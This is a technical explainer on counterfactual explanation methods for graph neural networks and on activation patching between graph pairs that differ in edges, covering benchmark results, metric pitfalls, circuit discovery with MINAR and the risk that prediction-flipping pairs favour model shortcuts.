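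In node classification, running the model on the whole graph is safest. *Empowering Counterfactual Reasoning over Graph Neural Networks through Inductivity* (Verma, Medya and colleagues, 2023) explained three-layer GCNs but kept four steps of the target's neighbourhood, because this preserved the model's accuracy. This is probably because a GCN scales messages by each node's number of neighbours, and a node three steps away may have neighbours four steps away.

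The change in probability is also worth recording, because recovery is a fraction of the output difference between the two runs, so a pair that barely crosses the decision boundary gives unstable results.

### Undoing edits

Abrate and Bonchi (2021), in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*, build this check into their search. The first stage adds and removes random edges until the prediction flips. The second stage goes back towards the original:

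1. Pick a few of the edits at random and undo them.
2. If the prediction is still flipped, keep the smaller set of edits and try undoing more at once next time.
3. If the flip is lost, put the edits back and try fewer.
4. When undoing one edit alone loses the flip, set that edit aside. Stop when every remaining edit has failed this test.

On brain networks from children with and without autism, the second stage brought the counterfactuals much closer to the original graphs. For one classifier, even the better version of the first stage left about a fifth of the counterfactuals more than 400 edits from the original. After both stages, the median distance was 9 edits, while the nearest real graph with the other label was about 1,000 edits away.

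The second stage also works on counterfactuals from other sources. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* (2023) applies it to real graphs from the dataset and brings them much closer to the inputs. The stage barely changed the output of another search, RCLI, which suggests that RCLI had left few redundant edits. *GRETEL* (2022), a framework for evaluating graph counterfactual explainers, notes that the method assumes all graphs have the same nodes. Pairs that differ only in their edges meet this condition.

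### Irredundant pairs and smallest pairs

A pair is irredundant if undoing any single edit loses the flip, but a smaller set of edits may also flip the prediction. Suppose a model predicts whether two marked nodes, S and T, are connected. S has one edge, to a hub, and the hub reaches T through three separate neighbours. Deleting the hub's edges to those neighbours disconnects S from T, and restoring any one of them reconnects the two. None of the three edits is redundant, yet deleting only the edge between S and the hub would have been enough. Undoing edits can't find this smaller solution, because the edge between S and the hub isn't one of the three that were deleted.

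Testing edits one at a time can miss a smaller subset that also flips the prediction. If a model's prediction depends on whether the number of edges is odd or even, deleting three edges flips it. Undoing one deletion restores the original prediction, but undoing two leaves a single deletion that still flips it.

Ruling this out means testing every subset. Five edits have $2^5 = 32$ subsets, and the results for the empty set and the full set are already known, which leaves 30 new runs. Thirty-seven edits have about 137 billion subsets. Removing redundant edits one at a time takes fewer runs, at most 15 for five edits and 703 for thirty-seven, even if the test starts again after each removal.

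Finding the smallest counterfactual is harder still. Verma and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard using set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every item. Their graph has a node for each set and each item, with edges from sets to the items they contain. The model gives a target node label 1 only if the target can reach every item, and the only permitted edits connect the target to sets. The smallest edit that changes its label from 0 to 1 therefore identifies the smallest cover. (The proof needs "reach" to mean within two steps, or edges to have a direction. Otherwise, one new edge could lead through a shared item to sets that the target never joined.)

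Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) list the problem for GNNs as NP-complete in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for simple neural networks, tree ensembles or nearest-neighbour models with binary inputs can guarantee a result within even an exponential factor of the best one. These proofs use an objective that combines prediction error with a penalty for the edits, and they do not cover GNNs.

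These are worst-case results, and small cases are often easy. A graph with 25 nodes has 300 pairs of nodes, so testing every single-edge edit takes 300 runs. A counterfactual with one edit is always the smallest possible. Proving that a three-edit counterfactual is the smallest takes 45,150 runs, which is practical for a small model. For a five-edit counterfactual, the proof would take about 335 million. For patching, irredundancy is a reasonable minimum standard, and an exhaustive search is worth running when the graph is small enough.

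### Relevance and plausibility

Neither test shows whether the edits changed anything relevant. On synthetic data, motif proximity (the share of edits that touch the motif) is a rough measure of relevance.

In BA-2Motifs, 110 of the 300 node pairs include a motif node, so random edits would score about 0.37. Scores should be compared with this chance level rather than with zero. For methods that only delete edges, the chance level is about 0.25, because six or seven of a graph's 25 or 26 edges touch the motif.

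A high score can still be misleading, because only 6 of those 110 possible edits to a house graph remove an edge of the house. When a rule determines the label, as it does here, a better check is to apply the rule to both graphs and see whether the true label changed.

A plausibility check can be as simple as requiring graphs to be connected. Huang and colleagues apply this rule in GCFExplainer's search because real molecules and proteins are usually connected. In BA-2Motifs, the edge totals suggest that the base graph is a tree. If so, deleting any edge outside the motif disconnects the graph, so the rule would allow single-edge deletions only inside the motif.

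The rule does not cover added edges, but an edge added between two base nodes creates a cycle in the base, which the training graphs would not have. A stricter comparison with the training data would reject those edits too, leaving only edits that convert one motif into the other.

### The September 2026 comparison

The broadest test of these properties is the September 2026 comparison by Villia and colleagues, which covers six explainers and the brute-force baseline, Random. The researchers retrained every method on their own data splits, using seven datasets for graph classification and four for node classification.

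They measured validity, the number of edits, motif proximity and running time. Their "fidelity" is the average fall in the probability of the original class, so higher is better, unlike the measure of the same name in the CF-GNNExplainer paper. They also measured "minimality", the share of all subsets of the edits that leave the prediction unchanged. These are the results for BA-2Motifs:

| Explainer | Validity | Edits | Motif proximity | Fidelity | Minimality | Seconds per graph |
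|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 4.30 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 2.94 |
| CF² | 79% | 5.06 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| D4Explainer | 88% | 36.72 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 7.90 |
| RSGG-CE | 96% | 8.53 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| GIST | 57% | 29.64 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.03 |

Random's search stopped at the first edit that flipped the prediction, so the 40% share of its flips that left the motif untouched depends partly on the order in which it tried the edits. If the order was random, edits that touched the motif were about 2.6 times as likely to flip the prediction as other edits. The model would then be more sensitive to the motif than to the base, but still substantially sensitive to the base.

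CF² scores almost the same as Random, but its score is more impressive because it only deletes edges and so has a lower chance level. RSGG-CE and GIST score close to chance. GCFExplainer's 4.3 edits are probably due to its settings. Villia and colleagues set its distance threshold to 0.05, which allows about five edits on graphs of this size, and the method does not reward using fewer.

The next table gives validity and edits for the other graph datasets, and motif proximity for those with a planted motif. The three-class set includes graphs with broken motifs. BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs add cliques, groups of nodes that are all connected to each other. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, and the last two datasets contain sentences labelled by sentiment.

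| Dataset | Random | GCFExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer | RSGG-CE | GIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, three classes | 100% / 1.00 / 0.24 | 100% / 1.44 / 0.40 | 49% / 1.80 / 0.59 | 100% / 1.00 / 0.39 | 100% / 8.37 / 0.26 | 73% / 29.86 / 0.27 |
| BA-3Motifs | 100% / 1.27 / 0.60 | 100% / 1.00 / 0.53 | 68% / 12.91 / 0.60 | 100% / 8.39 / 0.41 | 76% / 8.44 / 0.27 | 70% / 31.41 / 0.31 |
| BA-4Motifs | 100% / 1.24 / 0.65 | 100% / 1.00 / 0.57 | 61% / 6.82 / 0.97 | 100% / 5.77 / 0.42 | 100% / 4.29 / 0.27 | 79% / 31.09 / 0.30 |
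| BBBP | 65% / 1.57 | 100% / 16.82 | 22% / 2.05 | 90% / 10.49 | 34% / 4.67 | 38% / 27.95 |
| Graph-Twitter | 44% / 1.42 | 100% / 18.32 | 1% / 1.60 | 82% / 8.15 | 38% / 7.87 | 79% / 32.38 |
| Graph-SST5 | 54% / 1.36 | 100% / 17.23 | 6% / 2.18 | 86% / 9.01 | 45% / 8.74 | 80% / 25.67 |

Results on the three-class dataset show most clearly that a small edit can be irrelevant. Random again needed only one edit per graph, but 76% of those edits touched no motif node. On the real datasets, no method combined high validity with small edits. Random often ran out of time, while the methods that flipped at least 80% of predictions needed eight or more edits on average. D4Explainer's performance on these datasets also required long training, about 31 hours on Graph-SST5.

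For node classification, the table cells give validity, edits, motif proximity (synthetic data only) and minimality. Villia and colleagues report no D4Explainer results for the two citation networks, Cora and PubMed.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | D4Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 100% / 1.10 / 0.635 / 0.513 | 69% / 22.85 / 0.521 / 0.011 | 53% / 34.90 / 0.637 / 0.000 |
| Tree-Cycles | 39% / 1.00 / 0.589 / 0.500 | 35% / 4.65 / 0.984 / 0.004 | 100% / 1.33 / 0.723 / 0.904 |
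| Cora | 100% / 2.73 / 0.066 | 4% / 1.20 / 0.098 | none |
| PubMed | 100% / 2.26 / 0.223 | 88% / 6.61 / 0.039 | none |

CF-GNNExplainer achieved perfect validity on Cora, but this result is less useful than it looks. Its fidelity there was only 0.137, so many of the pairs it produced probably involve predictions that were already close to changing.

### A problem with the minimality score

CF-GNNExplainer deleted exactly one edge per node on Tree-Cycles, the smallest possible edit, yet its minimality was 0.5. A single edit has two subsets: the empty set, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and the edit itself, which flips it. If both count, 0.5 is the highest possible score.

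Random also used one edit per graph on BA-2Motifs but scored 1. A score of 1 would be correct if the calculation excluded the full set of edits, so the published scores don't seem to follow a single rule. GCFExplainer scored 0.5 on BA-3Motifs and BA-4Motifs, where its best counterfactuals had one edit, but its score also averages over larger counterfactuals for the same graphs.

Counting the full set also favours larger explanations. A perfect single edit scores 0.5. Five edits score 31/32, or 0.97, if all of them are necessary, and 16/32, or 0.5, if only one is.

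Another difficulty is the number of runs. GIST makes about 30 edits on average, so testing every subset would take roughly a billion runs per graph, and its score probably comes from a sample of subsets. A more useful figure is the number of edits that a researcher can undo, one after another, while the prediction stays flipped. This number is zero for an irredundant pair of any size.

### Why CF-GNNExplainer scored lower than before

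In the original tests, CF-GNNExplainer's accuracy was at least 94%, so its deletions were almost always inside motifs. In the 2026 comparison, its motif proximity was 0.635 on BA-Shapes and 0.589 on Tree-Cycles. The change of metric, the search settings or the explained model could each explain the difference.

The change of metric should have raised the scores, if anything. Every edge inside a motif also touches a motif node, so the same deletions would score at least as high on motif proximity as on accuracy. This may not hold, because Lucic and colleagues scored nodes that the model placed in a motif, whereas Villia and colleagues scored nodes that really belong to one. The newer metric may also count only the target's own motif, which would exclude deletions in a neighbouring one.

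Verma and colleagues' rerun of the original code also suggests that the metric is not the main cause. They measured the share of deleted edges that belonged to the motif, and CF-GNNExplainer scored 100% on Tree-Cycles and 96% on BA-Shapes.

The settings explain part of the difference on Tree-Cycles. Villia and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01, while the original paper and official code from Lucic and colleagues both use 0.1. Without momentum, an edge's gradient would have to average 0.2 over 500 iterations for the search to delete it, ten times the average needed at 0.1. That fits the fall in validity from 79% to 39%. But Verma and colleagues' rerun also flipped only 51% of predictions, with an average of 1.05 deletions, all inside the motif. On BA-Shapes, the official code uses 0.01, although the original paper gives 0.1.

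The explained model is therefore the most likely cause. Villia and colleagues trained new models, apparently on newly generated graphs, since their Tree-Cycles graph has 971 edges and the original had 975. Results on Cora also suggest that the set-up matters. CF-GNNExplainer flipped 100% of predictions in Villia and colleagues' study, but 19% and 49% in two experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

*Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, a 2025 reproducibility study by Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues, found similar sensitivity in CF². CF² flipped between 58% and 90% of predictions, depending on the classifier and the preprocessing.

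No published experiment distinguishes between these explanations for CF-GNNExplainer. A researcher could distinguish them by running the method on the original pretrained models, which are public, and scoring the same deletions with both metrics. Until then, it isn't safe to assume that the original 94% applies to a newly trained model.

### Attacks as counterfactual explainers

Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether adversarial attacks could serve as explainers. They reran five explainers with mixed success. They reproduced CF-GNNExplainer's results after retuning its settings, and GCFExplainer's results on a machine with 256 GB of memory. They could reproduce CLEAR's results only in part, because the Community data was unavailable and the method ran out of memory on larger datasets.

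For node classification, they used Nettack, which attacks the predictions for individual nodes, and restricted it to deleting edges within three steps of the target to match the explainers. On BA-Shapes, Nettack flipped more predictions than CF² when only a few deletions were allowed. For graph classification on the Mutagenicity dataset, however, the explainer GCFExplainer had better coverage than Meta Attack, and its counterfactuals were closer to the original graphs. This second result is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because Meta Attack was designed to damage a model's overall performance, not to find a close counterfactual for each graph.

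Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often Nettack flipped predictions. They did not measure how many of its deletions were inside a house motif, although BA-Shapes would have allowed it. Nettack is therefore a competitive way to find pairs in which the prediction flips, but it is unclear whether it is a good way to find pairs in which the property itself flips.

Lucic and colleagues distinguish attacks from counterfactual explanations partly by intent, since an attack is meant to fool the model and a counterfactual to explain it. But intent can't be determined from the pair, because Nettack and CF-GNNExplainer could delete the same edge and produce identical graphs.

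Verma and colleagues ran two explainers on the same node of a six-node cycle. CF-GNNExplainer deleted an edge and broke the cycle, so the new prediction, "not in a motif", was correct. Their own method, InduCE, added an edge. The node was still in the cycle, but the model now classified it as outside, which is the kind of error an adversarial attack aims to cause. They present this result as a useful discovery about the model's weaknesses.

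A better criterion is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this criterion to the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Applying it requires the true label of the edited graph, which a short program can compute for BA-2Motifs or Tree-Cycles, regardless of which method produced the edit.

On Cora, the label is a paper's topic, and deleting a citation from the graph doesn't change that topic. If the model's prediction was correct before the edit, any citation edit that flips the prediction makes it wrong. By this criterion, every such counterfactual on Cora is an adversarial example, including those from methods designed to explain predictions.

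## Patching activations between two graphs with different edges

Even when a pair has passed these checks, its two graphs have different edges, and a GNN uses the edges in every layer. A researcher therefore has to decide which edges the patched run should use, and this choice can change the result severalfold. The Eiffel Tower example doesn't have this problem, because both sentences have the same positions and the model connects them in the same way.

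### The procedure

1. Align the nodes by listing which node of the clean graph corresponds to each node of the corrupted graph. If the edits only add or remove edges, every node corresponds to itself.
2. Run the model on the clean graph and store every node's vector after every layer.
3. Run the model on the corrupted graph and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted graph again. After one chosen layer, replace one node's vector with its stored clean value, then let the remaining layers run.
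5. Compare the new output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs, and repeat for every node and layer.

A BA-2Motifs graph has 25 nodes, so a three-layer model needs 75 patched runs per pair, which takes very little computing time.

Software sometimes renumbers the nodes when it edits a graph. This doesn't affect patching if the researcher reorders the stored vectors in the same way, because GNNs are permutation-equivariant, meaning that renumbering the input nodes only renumbers the outputs in the same way. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, write this as $f(PX, PAP^T) = Py$, where $X$ holds the features, $A$ the edges, $y$ the outputs and $P$ the reordering.

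One way to test the alignment is to replace all the node vectors after layer 1 with their clean values and use the clean graph's edges from then on. The output should match the clean run's output exactly, and a wrong alignment will usually fail this test.

### Recovery and when it misleads

Let $s$ be the model's output, usually the score for the original class minus the score for the other class. Recovery is

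$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the clean graph scores 2, the corrupted graph −2 and the patched run 1, recovery is 3/4. Zhang and Nanda recommend using differences between raw scores (logits) because probabilities can hide components that make the model's answer worse.

Recovery becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) warns that tiny changes in score then produce enormous percentages. For example, if a patch moves the output by 1 on a pair with a gap of 10, and by 0.3 on a pair with a gap of 0.1, the recoveries are 0.1 and 3, and their average is 1.55. Dividing the total movement by the total gap gives 0.13, which describes the two results much better.

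Explainer pairs often have small gaps because many searches stop as soon as the prediction flips. A researcher can set a minimum gap or report how often a patch restores the original prediction. The authorship study uses a similar yes-or-no measure, checking whether the patched model still ranks the correct text above the wrong one. This measure is stable but doesn't capture the size of the effect.

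Recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when the gap is large. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies number comparison in language models, notes this even though its average gap is 10 to 13 logits. A value above 1 means the patch overshot the clean output, and a negative value means it pushed the output away from it.

Researchers should report these values as they are. In one test in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a circuit run with everything else set to zero scored −0.35, worse than the corrupted run. Cutting negative scores off at 0 would have hidden the circuit's harmful effect by making it appear to have none.

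A recovery of 0 doesn't prove that a node is irrelevant. Deleting an edge changes the vectors at both of its ends, and a model may respond only when both have their clean values, so restoring one end wouldn't recover the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend copying corrupted values into the clean run here, because corrupting either end would then break the behaviour. If either end is enough by itself, copying clean values into the corrupted run works better. Patching in both directions takes twice as much compute but covers both cases.

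### How far one deleted edge spreads

Suppose we delete the edge between nodes 3 and 4 in a path of six nodes, numbered 1 to 6. Every node starts with the value 1, and each layer adds the values of a node's neighbours to its own.

| After layer | Clean values, nodes 1 to 6 | Corrupted values | Nodes that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 3 and 4 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5 | 5, 7, 5, 5, 7, 5 | 2 to 5 |
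| 3 | 13, 22, 26, 26, 22, 13 | 12, 17, 12, 12, 17, 12 | all six |

If the readout adds up the final values, the clean graph scores 122 and the corrupted graph 82.

The change spreads faster in a GCN because each message is divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$. Deleting the edge lowers $d_3$ from 3 to 2 (counting the self-loop), so the message from node 3 to node 2 is divided by a smaller number. Node 2 therefore changes from 1.07 to 1.15 in the first layer, although it keeps both its neighbours. Nodes 2 to 5 all differ after layer 1, and every node differs after layer 2. A patching effect at node 2 in an early layer may reflect only this rescaling.

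Other designs spread the change differently:

- **Mean or attention over neighbours.** Only nodes 3 and 4 change in layer 1, as with a sum, because each node computes its weights from its own neighbours.
- **Maximum or minimum.** The change often dies out, because a node ignores any neighbour that doesn't hold the extreme value. Wu, Li and Mitra (2023), in *InkStream*, made 100 edge changes to each of two large graphs. On average, only about 3% of the nodes within reach of a change were affected.
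- **Attention between all nodes.** One model that El and colleagues tested lets every node attend to every other and ignores the edges, so deleting an edge has no effect at all. Another favours nodes that are close together in the graph. Deleting edge 3–4 separates the two halves of the path, so every node's attention weights can change in layer 1.
- **Normalisation across the graph.** A layer that rescales vectors using an average over the whole graph can pass a local change to every node at once.

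In real data, a single update can affect many nodes. Naman, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured this for a three-layer GNN in *RIPPLE++*. An update affected 0.06% of nodes, or about 100, in a citation network of 169,000 papers, and 0.7%, or about 17,500, in a denser network of 2.5 million products.

Early layers are therefore the best place to look for the direct effect of an edit. In the path example, patching node 3 after layer 3 restores 35% of the gap, and patching node 1, which is two steps from the deleted edge, still restores 2.5%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean value from a late layer already includes the effects of all the clean values before it. Node 3's final value reflects the edge's effect in all three layers, so the 35% doesn't show in which layer the model used the edge.

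### Which edges to use after the swap

After a patch, the remaining layers can pass messages along the corrupted graph's edges or the clean graph's. These are the recoveries in the path example when the patch comes after layer 1:

| Edges in layers 2 and 3 | No patch | Node 3 patched | Nodes 3 and 4 patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Clean | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1 |

With the corrupted edges, restoring both nodes recovers only a quarter of the gap. Every node has its clean value after layer 1, but nodes 3 and 4 still can't exchange messages in the next two layers. With the clean edges, restoring the edge alone gives a recovery of 0.55, before any node is patched. Patching node 3 then adds 0.225, so a researcher who reported the total of 0.775 for node 3 would be crediting it with an effect that comes mostly from the edge.

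Keeping the corrupted edges is a sensible default because the patch then changes only the vectors the researcher chose. Results with the clean edges are also useful, but they have to be compared with a baseline run that uses the clean edges and leaves the vectors unpatched.

A researcher can also patch the edge itself, one layer at a time. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) treats an edge as having a separate copy in each layer. Restoring edge 3–4 in only the first, second or third layer gives recoveries of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. These add up to 0.70, and the missing 0.30 comes from information that crosses the edge in more than one layer. He, Rafiey and colleagues show that in a linear GNN, the effects of removing several edges from the same layer add up exactly.

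Restoring an edge differs slightly from inserting its stored clean messages. In layer 2, a restored edge carries messages computed from the corrupted values of nodes 3 and 4. The stored messages were computed from the nodes' clean values, so inserting them also brings back part of the edge's effect in layer 1 and raises recovery from 0.20 to 0.30.

Evidence from a trained model suggests that an edge's effect depends on the layer. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, trained a small network to predict which edges a GNN does not need in each layer. In a question-answering model, one type of edge made up 73.5% of the graph, but the model needed only some of these edges in the first layer and none in the next two. Restoring an edge in every layer at once would hide this difference between layers.

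### When a missing message counts as zero

When an edge exists in only one graph, its message has no counterpart in the other run. It is tempting to use zero. Suppose a node receives the messages −2, −4 and −6, and the edit removes the edge that carries −2:

| Aggregation | Edge removed | Message set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −10 | −10 |
| Mean | −5 | −3.33 |
| Maximum | −4 | 0 |
| Attention with equal weights | −5 | −3.33 |

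Setting a missing edge's message to zero is correct only when the model sums messages. Naman and colleagues update sums efficiently this way, treating the old message as zero when an edge appears and the new one as zero when an edge disappears. For a mean, the divisor must also change. A maximum must be recomputed over the remaining neighbours if the lost message was the largest. With attention, the weights over the remaining neighbours must add up to 1, so the edge must be removed before the model computes them.

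Even with sum aggregation, the message should be zero, not the sender's vector. Many GNNs pass the vector through a small network before sending it, and a bias term in that network can turn a zero vector into a non-zero message. The safest approach is to give the model the list of edges for each layer and use its built-in aggregation.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues replace an unwanted message with a learned baseline vector instead of removing the edge, because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when a node has few. This tests whether the content of a message matters, while the sending node still counts as a neighbour. It would be a poor test for the suspected shortcut in BA-2Motifs, where all nodes have the same features. A baseline equal to the usual first-layer message could replace every message in that layer without changing the output, so every edge would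 look unnecessary even in a model that counts edges.

### Added nodes and pooled activations

Adding a node is the same as adding an isolated node and then connecting it. In a message-passing GNN with no normalisation across the graph, the isolated node has no effect on the other nodes, so any change in them comes from the new edges. A researcher can therefore put a placeholder in the graph that lacks the node, which gives both graphs' activation matrices the same number of rows. The placeholder must have no edges, and the readout must exclude it. Otherwise a summed readout would include its vector, and a mean would divide by too many nodes.

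A placeholder for the new node keeps the rows in order but doesn't provide a meaningful value to copy. It is better to patch the nodes that exist in both graphs and test the new node by removing its messages in one layer at a time.

*VINCENT* (2026), a model of drug interactions, keeps every atom and bond but replaces the vectors of selected atoms with a learned neutral vector. A small network then adjusts the vectors of atoms within two steps of the replaced fragment. This avoids unmatched nodes, but neither the neutral vector nor the adjustments come from running the model on a real molecule, so the result is closer to an ablation than to a patch between two inputs.

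Some pairs, including those with GCFExplainer's shared graphs and many with CLEAR's outputs, have no trustworthy alignment. For these pairs, the researcher can compare only activations that describe the whole graph, starting with the readout vector, which has the same length for both graphs.

Replacing the entire readout vector always gives a recovery of 1, because the prediction depends on nothing else, so only patches to some of its entries are informative. These patches can show which entries carry the difference between the graphs, but not which nodes or edges the difference came from. Some models also pool the node vectors after each earlier layer and pass all the pooled vectors to the classifier, which allows a rough comparison between layers.

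### Automated circuit discovery with MINAR

*MINAR*, a circuit-discovery toolbox for GNNs by He and colleagues, avoids most of these decisions by corrupting the features and leaving the edges unchanged, so every node and edge activation has an exact counterpart.

Their method scores the connections between individual neurons. A GNN applies the same neurons at every node, so one connection has as many activations as the graph has nodes. *MINAR* averages over them:

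$$\text{score}_{(i,j)} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \left(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\right) \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\, \mathcal{L}\left(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\right)$$

Here $z_i^{\,v}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at node $v$ on the clean graph $G$, and $z_i'^{\,v}$ is its activation on the corrupted graph $G'$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ compares the model's outputs for node $v$ on the two graphs, and the derivative measures how strongly neuron $j$ affects the loss. *MINAR* averages the scores over many pairs and then takes the absolute value. To build a circuit, it adds a path from input to output through each of the highest-scoring connections.

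Averaging the scores over nodes can identify a connection in the model that matters, but not the nodes where it matters. Positive and negative effects at different nodes can also cancel, because the absolute value is taken after averaging. For a pair of graphs that differ by one edge, it would be better to keep a separate score for each node.

The formula is also only a gradient-based approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) estimates the largest term that such approximations leave out. When this term is about as large as the score, the score can be badly wrong, even in sign. Deleting an edge can change activations sharply, so exact patching is safer wherever the model is small enough. One variant of *MINAR*'s score takes 20 steps between the clean and corrupted features. Applying this variant to edges would require fractional edges, which the model was not trained on.

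He and colleagues tested *MINAR* on a two-layer GNN that computes shortest paths. Each layer can carry out one step of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, in which a node adds each neighbour's distance from the source to the length of the connecting edge and keeps the smallest total. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes and the test graphs up to 200. The test loss is the sum of relative errors in the predicted distances.

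| Version of the model | Connections | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 18,240 | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 10 | 0.0545 |
| Circuit removed | 18,230 | 21,870.7 |

The circuit is sufficient and necessary. But this was an easy test of the scoring method, because He and colleagues had trained the model to use as few connections as possible. Ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same ten connections without using any clean or corrupted graphs. On a larger model trained on seven tasks, the gradient-based scores did better than the weights on most tasks, which is stronger evidence that pairs of clean and corrupted graphs help.

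Their most relevant result for this topic comes from a model trained to predict two things at once: a node's distance from the source and whether the source can reach it at all. The second task needs only the edges. *MINAR* found a circuit of 11 connections, almost identical to the shortest-path circuit, and He and colleagues then read its weights directly. The reachability score was

$$-0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance value}) + 2.6463$$

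The model had learned to classify a node as unreachable if its distance was large. The circuit alone reached 98.3% accuracy on reachability. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82.0%, the same as classifying every node as reachable.

The full model was 100% accurate on the test graphs, so its accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Lengthening the edges to a reachable node could expose it, because this changes the node's distance but not its reachability. By the formula, the score turns negative when the internal value exceeds about 9, so long enough edges should make the model classify the node as unreachable.

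Feature corruption worked here because the shortcut depends on edge lengths, which are features. For purely structural tasks such as finding bridges, He and colleagues mention changing the edges instead, but they don't test it.

In the six-node path, for example, edge 3–4 is a bridge because deleting it splits the path. Adding an edge between nodes 2 and 5 creates a cycle through nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5, so edge 3–4 is no longer a bridge. Both graphs contain all six nodes and edge 3–4, and only the messages along the new edge have no counterpart in the original path.

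### Activations outside the model's normal range

A node vector copied from a real run is normal in itself, but it may be inconsistent with the rest of the patched run. In the path example, each node's value after layer 1 is one more than its number of neighbours. Node 3's clean value therefore corresponds to two neighbours, but node 3 has only one in the corrupted graph, a combination that no real graph could produce.

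A model might respond to the mismatch between the patched activations and the graph's edges. Suppose a unit in layer 2 subtracts the number of messages arriving at a node from the number of neighbours recorded in layer 1, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. On every real graph the two numbers are equal, so the unit outputs 0. If the patched activation records one more neighbour than the node now has, the unit outputs 1. The weights that read this output were never fitted to any value but 0, so the patch could affect the prediction in almost any way.

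Using the clean edges after the patch solves the problem at node 3 but creates one at node 4, which now receives a message from a neighbour that didn't contribute to its current value. Patching both nodes removes the mismatch but reproduces the whole clean run, so it doesn't show where the difference in output arises.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call a route like this a hidden pathway. They built a small network in which inputs of class A score 0.25 or 0.5 and inputs of class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the B activations raised their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, the same values as class A. But in one of the two cases, the score came from a unit that was inactive for every natural input. The intervention would have seemed to identify the normal mechanism if judged by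 the output alone.

They also prove that, for almost any shape of natural data, patching single entries of a vector will eventually produce unnatural combinations. If the natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The result applies directly to patching parts of a readout vector.

An activation can leave its normal range without causing a problem, for example when it moves in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. Grant and colleagues also argue that the harm depends on what the patch is meant to show. An unnatural patch can still show that a component is able to change the prediction, but it is much weaker evidence that the model uses that component on ordinary graphs.

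For GNNs, a practical check is to record which units are active on a large set of real graphs and count how many others become active only after patching. It also helps to measure how far the patched vectors in later layers are from those of real graphs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends control patches of unrelated states. On graphs, a good control is a pair whose edit is the same size but changes neither the prediction nor the ground-truth property. If swapping vectors between those two graphs moves the output about as much as the patch under study, the mismatch between vectors and edges may cause both effects.

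## Whether pairs chosen to flip the prediction favour the model's shortcuts

Even careful patching can mislead if the pairs are lopsided. The concern about pairs from counterfactual explainers comes down to a short argument:

1. An explainer searches for the smallest edit that flips the prediction.
2. When a model relies on a shortcut, the smallest edit often changes the shortcut and leaves the ground-truth property alone.
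3. Patching can show an effect only for components whose activations differ between the two graphs.

If all three claims hold, a part of the model that detects the true property will look unimportant, because it does nearly the same thing in both runs.

No published study appears to have patched activations between the two graphs of a pair generated by an explainer, so nobody has measured this bias directly. The case for it rests on reasoning, examples simple enough to work out by hand, and indirect evidence from research on shortcuts and explanations.

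### What patching can detect

Patching an activation that is identical in both inputs of a pair changes nothing, so the recovery is exactly zero. Gradient-based scores like *MINAR*'s are also zero in this case, because they multiply the gradient by the difference between the two activations.

Researchers depend on the similarity between the two inputs in a pair. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, explains that carefully selected inputs control for "confounding circuitry". Comparing the two inputs removes whatever they share and leaves the circuit for the behaviour under study.

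According to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts patching for non-experts, an unchanged output after patching means that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. This is true only if "relevant" means relevant to the difference between the two inputs. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair, both sentences require a location as the answer. A component that detects this has the same activation in both runs, so patching it does nothing, even if the model could not answer without it.

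In a GNN, the effect is seldom exactly zero, because deleting one edge can change most node vectors within three layers. A unit that detects houses may shift slightly when a nearby edge is deleted. Its recovery would then be small, and a researcher could just as easily conclude that the unit is unimportant.

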